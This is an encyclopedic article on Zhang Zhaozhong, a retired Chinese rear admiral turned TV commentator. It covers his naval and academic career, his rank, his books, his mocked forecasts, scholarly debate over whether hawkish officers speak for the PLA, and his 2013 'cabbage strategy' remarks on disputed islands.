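# Zhang Zhaozhong: from PLA Navy rear admiral to online military commentator

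## Naval service, teaching post and rank

Zhang Zhaozhong (张召忠, born 1952) is a retired rear admiral of the Chinese navy who taught at the National Defense University in Beijing. Chinese viewers know him as a military commentator on the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), and a younger audience found him online after he retired in 2015. His nickname, "the Chief" (局座, *juzuo*), began as mockery of his forecasts, but he later adopted it. Foreign writers have sometimes made him sound like a commander, but according to the available record, he spent most of his roughly 45 years in uniform in desk or teaching jobs.

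The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises all of China's armed forces, and the PLA Navy is its naval branch. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. Under Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, the leadership often used it as a political instrument. It has since become a more professional force that offers technical expertise to policymakers, according to Mattis (2015) in *The PLA Puzzle in Chinese Politics*, though outsiders still find it hard to judge how much control the Party has over it. Zhang was one of the PLA's experts, specializing in weapons after earning a language degree.

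### From the navy to the lectern

Zhang grew up poor in a farming village in Yanshan County, Hebei province, and went to a trade school before joining the navy in 1970. He entered Peking University through a Cultural Revolution-era (1966–76) scheme that admitted workers, peasants and soldiers largely on the recommendation of their units. He wanted to be a missile engineer, but the university assigned him to study Arabic, and he graduated in 1978.

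The two dates and the story about missile engineering come from unofficial biographical summaries. The first date has some independent support. U.S. Embassy Beijing's *PLA Colonels on "Unrestricted Warfare"* (1999), a November report on new Chinese military books, credits Zhang with 30 years in the navy, which would put the start of his service in 1969 or 1970. The Arabic degree also appears in Sixth Tone's *Rear Admiral's Rally Cry to Youth Gets Lost in Laughter*, a 2016 profile in a Chinese English-language news outlet whose reporters interviewed Zhang. Much of what follows about his career depends on that profile, and probably in part on what Zhang chose to tell its reporters.

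He worked in Iraq as an Arabic interpreter, apparently during the Iran–Iraq War (1980–88). Sixth Tone traces his familiarity with warfare and advanced weapons to this posting. This is plausible, because Iraq was fighting with Soviet, French and Chinese equipment, and an interpreter on military business could have seen a good deal that China did not yet own. It is unclear how long he was there or exactly what work he did. Some accounts say he also served as an observer of the fighting.

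He then became a researcher for the navy. At least one other naval officer, Yin Zhuo, also moved from languages to weapons. Yin studied in France in the 1960s, enlisted in 1968 and took a postgraduate degree at what is now Beijing Foreign Studies University. *尹卓校友访谈（1978级研究生）*, an alumni interview with Yin (Yao, 2023), records that he went on to run the intelligence office of the navy's centre for equipment research. The military was trying to catch up with foreign technology and needed people who could read about it, who were often linguists. Zhang probably got his own research post partly because of this need, although few details of his work there are available.

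In 1998, aged 45 or 46, Zhang moved to the National Defense University to teach military strategy and weaponry. He later spent three months at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, the British Army's school for new officers, and returned to China in 2001. This was probably a short visit or exchange, since Sandhurst's main commissioning course takes most of a year and an officer of about 49 with three decades of service would not have needed it. The stay gave him some direct experience of a Western military.

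Zhang retired from the PLA in July 2015, at 63. The date is among the better-supported ones in his career because the month comes from a Sixth Tone profile published less than a year later, when the publication could ask Zhang himself. It matters for interpreting his statements because he was a serving officer until then.

### What a professor at the university controls

The PLA created the National Defense University in 1985 by merging three academies, for military, political and logistics studies. The university reports directly to the Central Military Commission and serves every branch, so Zhang could teach there and remain a naval officer. Most of its important students are officers in mid-career or later, on their way to senior posts.

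China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials' careers, lists Chang Wanquan, for example, as a student at the university in 1994–95 and director of its campaign research department from 1998 to 2000, so he was running a department there when Zhang arrived to teach. Chang later became minister of national defence and a member of the Central Military Commission, whereas Zhang made his name as a teacher and writer.

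By late 1999 Zhang was a professor and the director of the university's Military Science and Technology Education and Research Office, according to U.S. Embassy Beijing. This is the best evidence for his post, since foreign diplomats recorded it at the time and had no stake in his later fame. The title suggests authority over a syllabus, a research programme and presumably some staff. It gave him no command of ships or troops, and no say over which weapons the PLA bought or when it would use them. A president and a political commissar (the officer responsible for Party work) ran the university, and both posts went to men who held, or would soon hold, the rank of full general or admiral. The president when Zhang arrived was General Xing Shizhong.

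A professor can still have influence, since his students may go on to commands and his research may reach decision-makers. That influence is indirect and hard to trace, and it doesn't make his opinions PLA policy. China Brief's *Propaganda as Policy?* (2013), which analyzes outspoken Chinese officers in general, rejects the idea that they speak for the PLA on foreign affairs.

Readers who confuse Zhang's teaching post with his rank can be badly misled. In April 2018, Stilwell (2018), in *This admiral is a great barometer for what the Chinese might do next*, introduced him to an American military audience as "a leader in the Chinese Navy" and a professor at the university. Zhang had been retired for nearly three years, and "leader" would have overstated his role even before then, since his known work was interpreting, research and teaching. The mistake gives his remarks too much weight, because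 a fleet commander who talks about sinking American ships may be describing a plan, while a retired teacher almost certainly isn't.

### Rear admiral, major general

Zhang's rank in Chinese is 海军少将 (*haijun shaojiang*). *Haijun* means "navy", and *shaojiang* is the lowest of the PLA's three ranks of general. Chinese uses *shaojiang* in every service, but English calls an officer of this level a major general in an army or air force and a rear admiral in a navy. A translator who goes by *shaojiang* alone will therefore write "major general". The level is the same, but "rear admiral" is better because it shows that the rank is naval.

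American readers who see "Major General Zhang" may also place him a step too high, because an American major general wears two stars. Erickson (2026), an American specialist on the Chinese navy, equates a Chinese rear admiral with one star and a vice admiral or lieutenant general with two, and notes that Chinese ranks stop at three stars while American ranks go up to four. The PLA has no brigadier general, and the rank just below *shaojiang* is senior colonel, or senior captain in the navy. "Vice admiral" would be wrong for Zhang, since it is the next rank up.

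*Tangled in the Party Line*, a ChinaFile article about a newspaper interview Zhang gave, describes him as a major general in the PLA Air Force. The rank is the right level, but he served in the Navy. The mistake may have arisen because "major general", a correct translation of *shaojiang*, doesn't sound naval, and the university where he worked belonged to no single service. The article also calls him a lecturer, although he was a professor who had directed an office.

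It is less clear what sort of rear admiral Zhang was. In the PLA, an officer's authority depends less on his rank than on the grade of his post. Admiral Wu Shengli, who commanded the navy from 2006, held the grade of a Central Military Commission member, the second-highest. Specialists such as engineers, doctors and academics can follow a separate professional and technical career track, and some reach general's rank without commanding anyone in the field. One example is Li Zhao, an army engineer who developed anti-tank mines and minelaying systems. *李钊* (2013), his official biography on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website, calls him 专业技术少将, "professional and technical major general".

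It is unclear whether Zhang belonged in the same category. His professorship suggests that he did, because the PLA classes professor as a professional and technical title. But he was also a director, and the head of an office may hold an administrative post with its own grade. He seems more likely to have been graded on the technical ladder, though this is an inference from his jobs. In either case, his rank did not involve commanding a fleet. The date of his promotion is also uncertain. The diplomats who described his post in 1999 gave no rank for him, though they identified two other authors as senior colonels.

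### Magazines, a submarine novel and three books on war

In the 1980s, Zhang began explaining advanced military technology in popular military magazines and slowly gained a reputation as an expert. "When I was 30, I was already famous," he told Sixth Tone. He turned 30 in 1982, four years after finishing his Arabic degree and about a decade before he became a regular on television, so the claim is probably exaggerated, though it may be fair if he meant famous among readers of those magazines.

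Zhang also helped translate Tom Clancy's *The Hunt for Red October* (1984), a thriller about a Soviet captain who tries to defect to the United States with a new and very quiet missile submarine. The Naval Institute Press, an American publisher of professional books for naval officers, released the novel, and much of its appeal comes from its detailed descriptions of sonar, submarines and their crews. Zhang counts Clancy among his idols and has said he hopes to do something similar in China. The report that he helped translate the book comes from the 2016 profile, and the date of the Chinese edition is uncertain.

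The books he wrote himself are easier to trace. He published three in 1999, and U.S. Embassy Beijing recorded their publishers and dates and summarised their arguments. Many such books came out in China that year, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo and American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a strike Washington called a mistake.

China Youth Press published *Who Will Win the Next War?* in March. Zhang thought a major war unlikely in the early twenty-first century, though smaller confrontations were quite possible. He believed the gravest threat now came from the air, citing the Gulf War of 1991 and the American strikes on Iraq in December 1998. He proposed mostly organisational changes. He wanted China to focus on the quality of its weapons rather than their number, and to let the military buy from the civilian market. To avoid conflicts of interest, he wanted the officials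 who decide on weapons to be separate from the departments that advise on them. He also wanted all forces in a region under one command, whatever their service, partly to protect China's waters. The PLA made a similar change in 2016, when it replaced its military regions with five joint theatre commands. Zhang's proposal was sensible, but many others had wanted the same change, so the reform doesn't prove that he influenced it.

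In July the PLA's own publishing house issued *How Far Is War From Us?*, a 580-page, mostly technical book. It focuses on information, describing how sensors, computers and communications connect tanks, ships and aircraft, and how this changes tactics and organisation. Zhang drew heavily on open American material, including Defense Department documents and websites, and on the futurist Alvin Toffler, who argued that an information age was replacing the industrial one. Zhang also suggested replacing soldiers' benefits in kind with money, so that they could find housing and schooling on the market instead of living in a separate military society.

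*Who Is the Next Target?*, also published by China Youth Press, came out in September and dealt with Kosovo. Zhang called the war an unjustified intervention in Yugoslavia's internal affairs and asked where an expanding NATO would turn next. But he also concluded from Russia's decline that China needed workable relations with the United States, Japan and other large countries. He considered disputes with Washington normal and thought an alliance would be abnormal. The American diplomats found this more measured than much of what Chinese bookshops were selling that year. Zhang put China at least twenty years behind the United States in science and technology, and cited the visa queue outside the American embassy as evidence of a brain drain.

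The book's military lessons are of mixed quality. Zhang noted that Serbian decoys had kept tank losses far below what NATO believed and recommended that China consider similar tricks, a point that has held up well. He also wrote that only 20 percent of American guided missiles had reached their targets, because scouts on mountaintops reported launches from ships and people below then fired at the missiles with rifles, machine guns and even revolvers. This is very hard to believe, since a cruise missile crosses a rifleman's view in seconds and hitting one with a revolver would take extraordinary luck. But the story suited the book's larger claim that the side that best combines people with technology wins, even against superior weapons. Zhang tied this claim to Mao's victories over better-armed enemies.

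## Television predictions compared with events

Zhang was already appearing on CCTV by the time those books came out, though accounts differ on when he began. Unofficial biographical summaries list him as a guest analyst on the programme *Military World* (军事天地) from 1991 to 2004. Sixth Tone says only that he became a regular in the 1990s and was one of the first military advisers to appear on the network. Miles Yu, in a 2012 Washington Times column, called him the station's chief military commentator since 1998. All three accounts could be roughly right, since he may have been an occasional guest for years before becoming a regular, and 1998 is also the year he joined the National Defense University. "Chief commentator" probably described his prominence rather than a formal post.

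Zhang became widely known through the Iraq War in 2003, when CCTV showed military attacks live for the first time and invited him to explain them. He spoke Arabic and had worked in Iraq. From 2006 he was a regular guest on *Defense Review Weekly* (防务新观察), and he also appeared on Beijing TV and Hong Kong's Phoenix TV. *China's military hawks take the offensive* (2013), a Reuters report by David Lague, describes about 20 officers who had become media performers and calls Zhang the best known of the hawks among them.

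Zhang's reputation comes mostly from six claims. Two of them, about Iraq and Libya, proved wrong. The other four are about what would happen in wars that have not taken place.

| Date | Broadcast | Claim | What happened | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2003 | CCTV war coverage | The Republican Guard would resist strongly in Baghdad | Baghdad fell on 9 April | Several conflicting versions |
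| October 2011 | Unknown | Gaddafi could not be in Sirte | Rebels caught and killed him there a day later | Second-hand |
| 30 April 2012 | *Defense Review Weekly* | Fishing boats with explosives could destroy a Zumwalt destroyer | No such attack | Good: dated, with quotations |
| 12 August 2012 | State television, programme unknown | The United States would "run like a rabbit" in a war over the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands | No war | Fair: one dated report |
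| 2013 | A CCTV military show | Kelp ropes could keep American submarines out of the Yellow Sea | No known trial | Weak: paraphrase only |
| February 2014 | *Cross-Straits* (海峡两岸) | Smog is the best defence against laser weapons | No test in combat | Good: long quotations |

### Baghdad and Sirte

Zhang plainly expected Iraq to fight much harder than it did, but his exact words are difficult to establish. Sixth Tone reports that he predicted strong resistance from the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's elite troops. Reuters quotes him saying that the invaders would be "engulfed in the vast ocean of a people's war", Mao's term for a war in which the whole population fights. According to *China* (2011), an article on the citizen-media site Global Voices, he forecast years of attrition and told CCTV, a day before Baghdad fell, that Iraqis stood behind the Hussein family. Yu's column says he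 insisted, the day before the invasion, that the Americans would never attack.

That last version does not fit well with the others. The timing is also a little suspicious, because many of the stories about Zhang have him speaking a day or a few hours before events prove him wrong. Some of this probably comes from retelling. The core of the story is sound, though, because Reuters reported that Zhang later conceded on television that he had lacked intelligence on Iraq's forces beyond what he found on the internet.

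Many others made the same mistake. On the day the invasion began, VOA's *Republican Guards Could Provide Greatest Resistance in US-Iraq War* (2003) reported that military analysts expected the Republican Guard to fight hardest. Two weeks later, on WBUR's *Battle for Baghdad* (2003), the American academic Eugene Gholz predicted street-to-street guerrilla fighting in the city. But two days before the war, Thomas Rhame, a retired American general whose division had fought the Guard in 1991, called its troops "simply terrible" in the Mail & Guardian's *Saddam's elite troops not 'worth a crap'* (2003).

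Zhang's forecast also followed from his 1999 argument that a people with the right tactics could beat superior weapons. He was not alone in the PLA. *Chinese Views of the US War in Iraq* (2003), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, found that in June 2003 some Chinese military writers credited the American victory to information technology, while others were still interested in the unconventional tactics that Iraq had used or could have used.

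Zhang's August 2011 forecasts about Libya are better evidence than the more famous Sirte remark because Global Voices preserves their Chinese wording. Zhang told CCTV that Muammar Gaddafi had held out for five months and could easily last until the same time the next year. He also thought the rebels had little chance of entering Tripoli before Ramadan ended at the end of August, but they were in the city by 21 August.

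CCTV called him back to explain. He replied that the Libyan people had deceived him, since they hated Gaddafi but acted like loyal supporters whenever a camera was near. He called them all "performance artists". Users of Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, asked whether North Koreans would fool him too. His explanation unintentionally identified his mistake, which was to take displays of loyalty under a dictatorship as evidence that people would fight for the dictator. If Global Voices has the 2003 interview right, he had made the same mistake about Iraq eight years earlier, and repeating it counts against him more than either forecast alone.

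Sixth Tone, citing the magazine *China Newsweek*, reports that Zhang said there was no way Gaddafi was hiding in Sirte, and that rebels found him there the next day, 20 October. According to Yu's column, Zhang said only that the rebels had failed to locate Gaddafi's hiding place, which would have been true at the time.

### Fishing boats and a rabbit

The Zumwalt is a class of American destroyer designed to reflect very little radar and to operate both close to shore and on the open sea. Zhang told viewers he could send several dozen small fishing boats loaded with explosives to creep up on one and blow holes in its hull. Yu reported this within two days. In June, Lincoln Daily News (2012) carried an Associated Press story that quoted Zhang as adding that the ship "would be a goner."

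The idea has some basis. In October 2000 two suicide bombers in a small boat blew a hole in the destroyer USS *Cole* and killed 17 sailors, but the *Cole* was refuelling in the port of Aden. A destroyer at sea is far faster than a fishing boat and can fire on it from miles away, and the boats would first have to find a ship built to be hard to detect. In the Associated Press version, Zhang expects only some boats to get through, if enough set out. That claim is more reasonable, especially for crowded coastal waters, where a captain would hesitate to shoot at what might be real fishermen.

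He also complained that the ship "places all eggs in one basket" by combining so many new technologies. Critics in Washington had related worries. Each destroyer cost $3.1 billion, about twice the price of existing ones, and the navy had cut its plan from 32 ships to three, according to another Associated Press (2012) story. The first delivery was expected in 2014, according to the same story, but the lead ship did not reach its home port until December 2016 (U.S. Navy, *Navy's Most Advanced Surface Ship Arrives in San Diego*, 2016). The delay gives some support to Zhang's doubts about the design, but not to his claim about fishing boats.

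His "rabbit" remark concerned the uninhabited islands that Japan controls and calls the Senkakus, and that China claims and calls the Diaoyu. The United States has a defence treaty with Japan, and in April 2014 President Barack Obama said that the treaty covered the islands. His statement is some evidence against Zhang, though weaker than if the United States had actually fought to defend them.

Zhang made a more careful prediction the same year, during a standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. He told an internet forum run by the *People's Daily* that a clash would be short and that outside countries probably wouldn't intervene. He compared the Philippines' best warship, a 3,000-tonne American coast guard cutter from the 1960s, with an 18,000-tonne Chinese landing ship. China took control of the shoal without the clash he described, and no outside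 power used force to stop it. The result fits his general view of the balance of power.

### What kelp and smog can do

Kelp farmers in northern China hang their crop from long anchored ropes, held near the surface by floats. Paraphrases of Zhang's idea suggest he thought a submarine would get caught in these ropes. Loose rope can jam a propeller, and in 2005 fishing nets helped to trap a small Russian submarine off Kamchatka until a British team cut it free. Nets are less likely to stop a large submarine. In 1990 the British nuclear submarine HMS *Trenchant* snagged a trawler's nets in the Firth of Clyde and dragged the trawler under, killing its crew of four.

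The farms also cover too little water to keep submarines out of the Yellow Sea. Li, Su and colleagues (2023) studied a disease outbreak that damaged more than 9,300 hectares (93 square kilometres) of kelp off Rongcheng, in Shandong province, one of the main growing areas. Even if all the farms together covered 20 times that area, they would take up only about half of one percent of the sea's roughly 380,000 square kilometres. Kelp ropes might hinder a small submarine close to shore, but the farms lie near the coast, and a submarine could fire missiles from well outside them.

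The smog claim has a much sounder basis in physics. The US Navy had announced plans to put its first laser weapon on a transport ship, the USS *Ponce*. Zhang said that lasers were "most afraid of smog", which would cut their range from 10 kilometres to one, according to the South China Morning Post's *Smog is China's top defence against US laser weapons*. New Tang Dynasty Television, a broadcaster hostile to Beijing, quotes him as saying that a laser couldn't penetrate smog at all once PM2.5, the concentration of fine particles, reached 400, 500 or 600 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Northern Chinese cities did sometimes reach those levels.

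Particles in the air scatter and absorb light. The share of a beam that remains after *L* kilometres is e^(−β*L*), where β is the rate at which the air weakens it. β is usually taken to be about 3.9 divided by the visibility in kilometres. When visibility is 10 kilometres, about 68 percent of visible light gets across one kilometre. When smog cuts visibility to one kilometre, only about 2 percent does. Infrared lasers do somewhat better in haze but still lose most of their power. If visibility falls to a tenth, a beam loses the same share of its light in a tenth of the distance, so Zhang's ratio of 10 kilometres to one is reasonable for severe smog. His claim that nothing gets through is wrong, because the beam weakens gradually.

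The idea of smog as a defence is much harder to support. The *Ponce* was no threat to Beijing, since it was going to the Middle East with a 30-kilowatt laser that could slowly burn through a drone, according to Popular Science's *China Plans To Defeat American Lasers With Smoke*. Smog also drifts with the wind, interferes with the defender's own optical equipment and makes people ill. Chu-Fang Wang, a Taiwanese environmental scientist, told New Tang Dynasty Television that smog does divert lasers but that nobody could simply rely on it for protection. Armies make their own smoke for this purpose, and Popular Science shows an experimental PLA truck that fires smoke canisters. A month after the broadcast, Chen's *US lasers?* reported that Chinese researchers were also working on reflective coatings, which they said would protect equipment on clear days too.

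Zhang complained that people had taken his remark out of context, according to TheBlaze's *Chinese Official* (2014). A longer quotation in International Business Times' *Zhang Zhaozhong's comments on thick smog is best defence against US laser* supports his complaint. In it, he says the weapon "only works when the weather is good", which is an ordinary criticism of lasers. But he was speaking to people who had to breathe the smog, and state media had already tried to find advantages in it. *The Desolation of Smog* (O'Brien, 2014) mentions a list of smog's benefits that a CCTV editor had published in December. Many viewers took Zhang's comment as another excuse.

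### The claims in his favour

Zhang's admirers say he first became famous by correctly predicting the course of the 1991 Gulf War. Such a prediction would be to his credit, since many people expected a long and bloody ground campaign and it lasted only about 100 hours. But the claim comes from unofficial biographical summaries that give no quotation, date or programme. He may have been right, but without his words it is impossible to tell whether he predicted a quick coalition victory or just explained one well as it unfolded.

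The story about the *Vikramaditya*, an aircraft carrier that Russia was refitting for India, comes from the same kind of source. In 2012 Zhang supposedly said he hoped the ship wouldn't catch fire, hours before seven of its eight boilers failed on a sea trial. Fans then called him a "causality weapon" (因果律武器), as if his words had caused the breakdown. The trials had been running since June and the failure became public in September, so the claim that he spoke only hours earlier needs a dated recording to support it. Even with one, he deserves little credit for a forecast, because the remark was a sarcastic wish about a fire and the actual fault was in the boilers' insulation.

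The argument about the Iraqi insurgency is more serious. American troops did end up in a long guerrilla war. Three years after the invasion, Sun Bigan, a former Chinese ambassador to Iraq, concluded in *重读伊拉克战争* that the United States had won the war while Iraq had lost the peace. If Zhang did predict years of attrition, as Global Voices reports, he was closer to being right than his critics allow.

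The later insurgency does not make Zhang's forecast about the fall of Baghdad correct. He expected Saddam's army and a loyal population to hold up the invaders, but they didn't, and the insurgency grew after the government he thought they would defend had gone. According to a passage reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Cousin Abu is Most Right* (2008), the insurgency exploded several months after Saddam's fall, "was not foreordained", and was the result of folly by the war's planners. An interviewee on PBS's *todd ricks* in January 2004 suggested that a slower and bloodier campaign might have led to a better peace. On that view, the insurgency came partly because Baghdad fell so easily, which is nearly the opposite of what Zhang forecast.

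### A nickname in place of a score

Because of these errors, Chinese internet users nicknamed Zhang "chief of the Strategic Fool-You Agency" (战略忽悠局局长). The verb *huyou* (忽悠) means to fool someone with talk, and the short form of the nickname, *juzuo*, is an old-fashioned, deferential way to address the head of a bureau. Some people later thought he was fooling foreigners on purpose. It is unclear who coined the name or exactly when.

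Online jokes about Zhang built on earlier ones. China Digital Times reports that by 2012 Weibo users were treating his praise as a curse, and one shared a screenshot of him saying on CCTV that China's political situation was stable. After the kelp broadcast, pictures of Zhang draped in seaweed spread online. After his later smog remark, one commenter congratulated him on having kelp for the submarines and smog for the lasers. By then people were waiting for his next blunder, and his more ordinary comments were unlikely to be remembered.

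Nobody can work out Zhang's accuracy from his famous forecasts about Baghdad and Sirte, because people remembered them for being wrong. If he appeared once a week for ten years and made two checkable forecasts each time, he would have made about 1,000 forecasts. The famous failures over Iraq and Libya would be a tiny fraction of these, and the rest could have been mostly right or mostly wrong.

Some items on the usual lists aren't clear errors. Yu mocks Zhang for giving a North Korean satellite launch an 80 percent chance of success in April 2012, a day before it failed, and an Indian missile test 60 percent shortly before it succeeded. An 80 percent forecast should fail one time in five, and the 60 percent forecast favored the outcome that occurred. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as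 0. Lower scores are better. Zhang's two scores are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by always saying 50 percent, but two forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. Nobody appears to have published a fair test, which would pick broadcasts by date, without regard to what happened next, and score every forecast in them.

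## How far he spoke for the military or the Party

How much Zhang's forecasts and threats matter depends partly on whom he spoke for. Different observers have taken him for a voice of PLA policy, an independent expert, a worker in the propaganda system or a deliberate deceiver of foreigners. The evidence fits propaganda work best, although he seems to have chosen many of his own arguments. There is very little evidence that he deliberately deceived foreigners.

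### His own account of the job

The Beijing Daily interviewed Zhang on 21 August about his 20 years of television commentary. The year was almost certainly 2012, because other Chinese outlets carried very similar remarks by him a week later that year. Asked what a successful commentator needs apart from wide knowledge, Zhang said that political quality mattered most, and that it required a commentator to "stay in line with the party's Central Committee unconditionally". He also wanted commentators to have the self-discipline to keep their viewers' respect.

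Someone posted part of this answer on Weibo, which angered many of Zhang's viewers. According to ChinaFile, one user who had often watched him as a military expert now called him "nothing more than a microphone" for the Party and stopped watching his show. Viewers seem to have been upset that he openly ranked loyalty above knowledge, since they must already have known that a serving officer on state television had official approval.

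ChinaFile objected that the post, limited to 140 characters, left out most of what he said. In the rest of the interview, Zhang described going on air when a war or crisis had just begun and there was no time to gather material. The commentator has to explain events from what he already knows about weapons, tactics and diplomacy, and ideally offer a new idea. Zhang said the hardest part was sticking to principles and avoiding mistakes while raising the ratings.

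ChinaFile went too far in concluding that Zhang valued knowledge at least as much as political quality, because he had just said that political quality mattered more. Still, while a commentator may be able to work out from the Party line which side to favour, he can't use it to judge, an hour after an attack, how long a city can hold out. Zhang must have supplied much of that kind of analysis himself.

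### Chubb's argument about the hawks

Andrew Chubb, then a doctoral student at the University of Western Australia, published the most careful study of officers like Zhang in two articles in the summer of 2013. The first, in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, examined the careers of several hawks, meaning serving or retired officers who publicly urge a harder line than official policy. Foreign media often treated their remarks as the views of senior commanders, who seldom discuss policy in public. Chubb considered three common explanations and found some truth in each, but thought they all missed the hawks' main job.

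Chubb thought the hawks must have had at least the consent of the propaganda authorities, because they had appeared for years in media that the Party controls centrally. He agreed that they had no operational authority, which was why some analysts dismissed them as irrelevant.

Other analysts saw the hawks as part of a faction, whose powerful patrons used them to press the leadership for tougher policies. Chubb replied that the hawks behaved like people following rules. His main example was Luo Yuan, a retired major general from the Academy of Military Sciences and the son of a senior intelligence official. When the PLA banned its staff from online discussion in 2010, Luo stopped writing his popular blogs at once. He joined Weibo only in February 2013, after the PLA relaxed the rule for some military scholars. Luo also said that the hawk's role must be "designed properly at the highest level",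 and compared hawks and doves to opera performers in different masks.

The last explanation was that the hawks voiced the policy preferences of the PLA as an institution. Chubb found that they came from research, intelligence and propaganda backgrounds, and that other military men disliked what they did. In April 2013 Wang Hongguang, a recently retired lieutenant general, complained that military pundits had "misled the audience" and interfered with high-level decisions. Dai Xu, an air force senior colonel and Chubb's other main case, had spent most of his career in political work. In 2009 he told an audience at his old political academy that nothing was off-limits in thinking, but "propaganda is subject to discipline".

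Chubb placed the hawks in the PLA's external propaganda system, its organised publicity work for foreign audiences. But the PLA had strengthened that system from 2006 to look less threatening, and the hawks made the PLA look more threatening. In his second China Brief article, Chubb answered this objection by saying that external propaganda also reaches Chinese audiences, who want to know that the PLA can and will fight. A threat could therefore be useful both at home and abroad.

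He described how this might have worked during the 2012 standoff at Scarborough Shoal. Luo criticised the government for easing tensions and called for troops. The *Global Times*, a nationalist Party newspaper, published a poll in which nearly 80 percent of respondents supported military retaliation against provocation. The Foreign Ministry posted an article from the military newspaper describing the dispute as a matter of national dignity and even social stability, while Chinese diplomats told their Philippine counterparts how much public pressure they were under. If Manila believed all this, it would think Beijing couldn't back down and a small clash might become a war, and China could then get what it wanted without fighting.

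Chubb saw the same pattern after Japan's government bought three of the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands in September 2012. Chinese government ships entered the surrounding territorial waters on more than 50 days in the following year, compared with two entries the year before. Meanwhile, Chinese officers and newspapers warned Japan that resistance could lead to war.

Chubb argued that hard-line talk made remote rocks seem important to people at home and directed public anger at foreigners. People who thought the government too soft could also believe that a tough faction inside the system was on their side.

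The argument about Chinese audiences is better supported than the one about deterrence. Luo and Dai had large followings, and their phrases spread widely online. But the Philippine president, Benigno Aquino, publicly said Luo's call for troops lacked substance. His ships could have left the shoal for any of several reasons, including bad weather and an American attempt to arrange a mutual withdrawal. Chubb himself wrote that the decision involved much more than the hawks' comments. Newspapers also had a commercial reason to print talk of war, so a burst of it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone planned all of it.

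### What the argument shows about Zhang

Chubb gave Zhang a shorter section. Chinese sources described Luo and Dai as "external propaganda experts", a title the PLA's political department gave to selected officers, but Chubb found no such description of Zhang. Chubb's conclusion that "most if not all" of the hawks held this appointment therefore isn't established for Zhang.

Zhang worked under close supervision. In 2011 he said that an interview with foreign media would require approval from the central government's information office, the PLA's External Propaganda Bureau and his own university's propaganda department. He also needed special permission to appear on provincial television, except on Beijing TV.

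In late August 2012, a reporter from China Youth Online pressed Zhang about his mistakes on Iraq and Libya, and he replied that he was completely consistent with the Foreign Ministry and the central leadership. "Talking differently from the party center is impossible," he said. He also called CCTV the Party's front line in propaganda and public opinion, a comment that China Youth Online cut from its version. He said much the same thing to two reporters within a week, so the Weibo post about the Beijing Daily interview was less misleading than ChinaFile thought.

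Chubb suggested that Zhang's worst forecasts might have reflected what his superiors wanted rather than his own misjudgement. This may be partly true, since Beijing opposed the invasion of Iraq and criticised the bombing of Libya, which gave a loyal commentator reason to dwell on the attackers' difficulties. But neither position required him to predict that Gaddafi would last another year, and the "performance artists" excuse sounds very much like Zhang's own.

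The best evidence that he was an independent expert is a broadcast from April 2011, in which Zhang said that a Pentagon report on China wasn't especially hostile and that talk of American "encirclement" belonged to the Cold War. Dai Xu had written a book claiming that the United States was encircling China, so Zhang was not repeating the other hawks. His comment didn't conflict with official policy, though, since the Chinese government also wanted workable relations with the United States. The following year he told the *Global Times* that China had more than a million traitors, a claim much closer to the sense of danger that Luo and Dai tried to create.

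The authorities probably decided whether Zhang could appear as an expert and which positions he had to respect, but let him choose his own arguments. His long run on television shows that they found him acceptable, not that they approved each remark beforehand.

### Wrapping islands like a cabbage

The strongest evidence for treating Zhang's comments as official policy is an interview with Beijing TV that the *Global Times* website published on 27 May 2013. He needed no special permission to appear on Beijing TV, so the appearance alone doesn't show that senior officials had approved what he said.

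The host showed a map of eight islands and reefs in Philippine hands and asked what China should do about them. Zhang began with Scarborough Shoal, which China calls Huangyan Island. According to the translation in the Inquirer's *China's salami-slicing cabbage strategy to seize PH islands and reefs* (2013), he described three layers. Chinese fishermen worked in and around the lagoon. Ships from two civilian agencies, fisheries administration and marine surveillance, patrolled around them, and navy warships formed the outer ring. "The island is thus wrapped layer by layer like a cabbage," he said.

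A Philippine ship would have to get past the navy and then the civilian patrols to reach the fishermen. Using force would also be awkward, because the boats at the centre are civilian and any clash with them could bring in the warships. Zhang stressed that China had not gone to war, and argued that the Philippines had lost any right to enter when it pointed guns at Chinese fishermen in April 2012.

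"We should do more such things in the future," he said. He then turned to the small Philippine outposts, where a few soldiers lived without their own food or drinking water. He said Chinese ships could stop supplies from reaching them, the soldiers would leave after a week or two, and China would never let them back. This was a call for a blockade, although he presented it as an alternative to fighting.

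Zhang named Scarborough, Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal as China's greatest recent achievements in the area. China had held Mischief Reef since the mid-1990s, but it had only begun to surround Second Thomas Shoal. About a dozen Filipino marines were still living there on the BRP *Sierra Madre*, an old landing ship that Manila had deliberately grounded in 1999. On 8 May a Chinese frigate, two surveillance ships and 30 fishing boats had appeared nearby, according to Malaya's *After Scarborough, is Ayungin next?* (2013).

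The interview reached Manila through one English translation, by Chan Kai Yee for the China Daily Mail website. *Malaya*, a Manila newspaper, headlined it as a Chinese general's boast about a takeover. *Chinese general reveals 'strategy' for Panatag takeover*, by Diola in the Philippine Star, likewise presented Zhang as disclosing what the Chinese military was doing. *That Chinese bully* (2013), a newspaper column that reprinted the whole translation, used it as proof that China had become greedy.

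Philippine officials were reacting mostly to the ships. The defence secretary, Voltaire Gazmin, promised to fight "up to the last soldier standing" for Second Thomas Shoal, and other officials feared that China would cut off the marines' supplies. Ian Storey, a scholar in Singapore, told the newspaper Malaya that a blockade was possible, but he found it hard to imagine China taking the shoal by force.

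That autumn the New York Times Magazine quoted Zhang and reported that China was now using the cabbage strategy at Second Thomas. The Philippine Star's *China should take more territory from Phl* presented this as advice from a "ranking Chinese military officer". When reporters asked Gazmin about it, he answered, "They should not touch our territory," according to The Philippine Star (2013). Gulf Times reported that years later a senator showed the foreign secretary, Teodoro Locsin, an article on the strategy, and Locsin said China's policy should compel Manila to spend more on military modernisation.

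In the interview, Zhang described and justified an operation at Scarborough that had been under way for a year. The Philippines already knew about the ships, so he doesn't seem to have revealed a secret plan. His remarks about the outposts were a proposal. He said "if we carry out", as someone would when talking about a policy that the government has not yet adopted.

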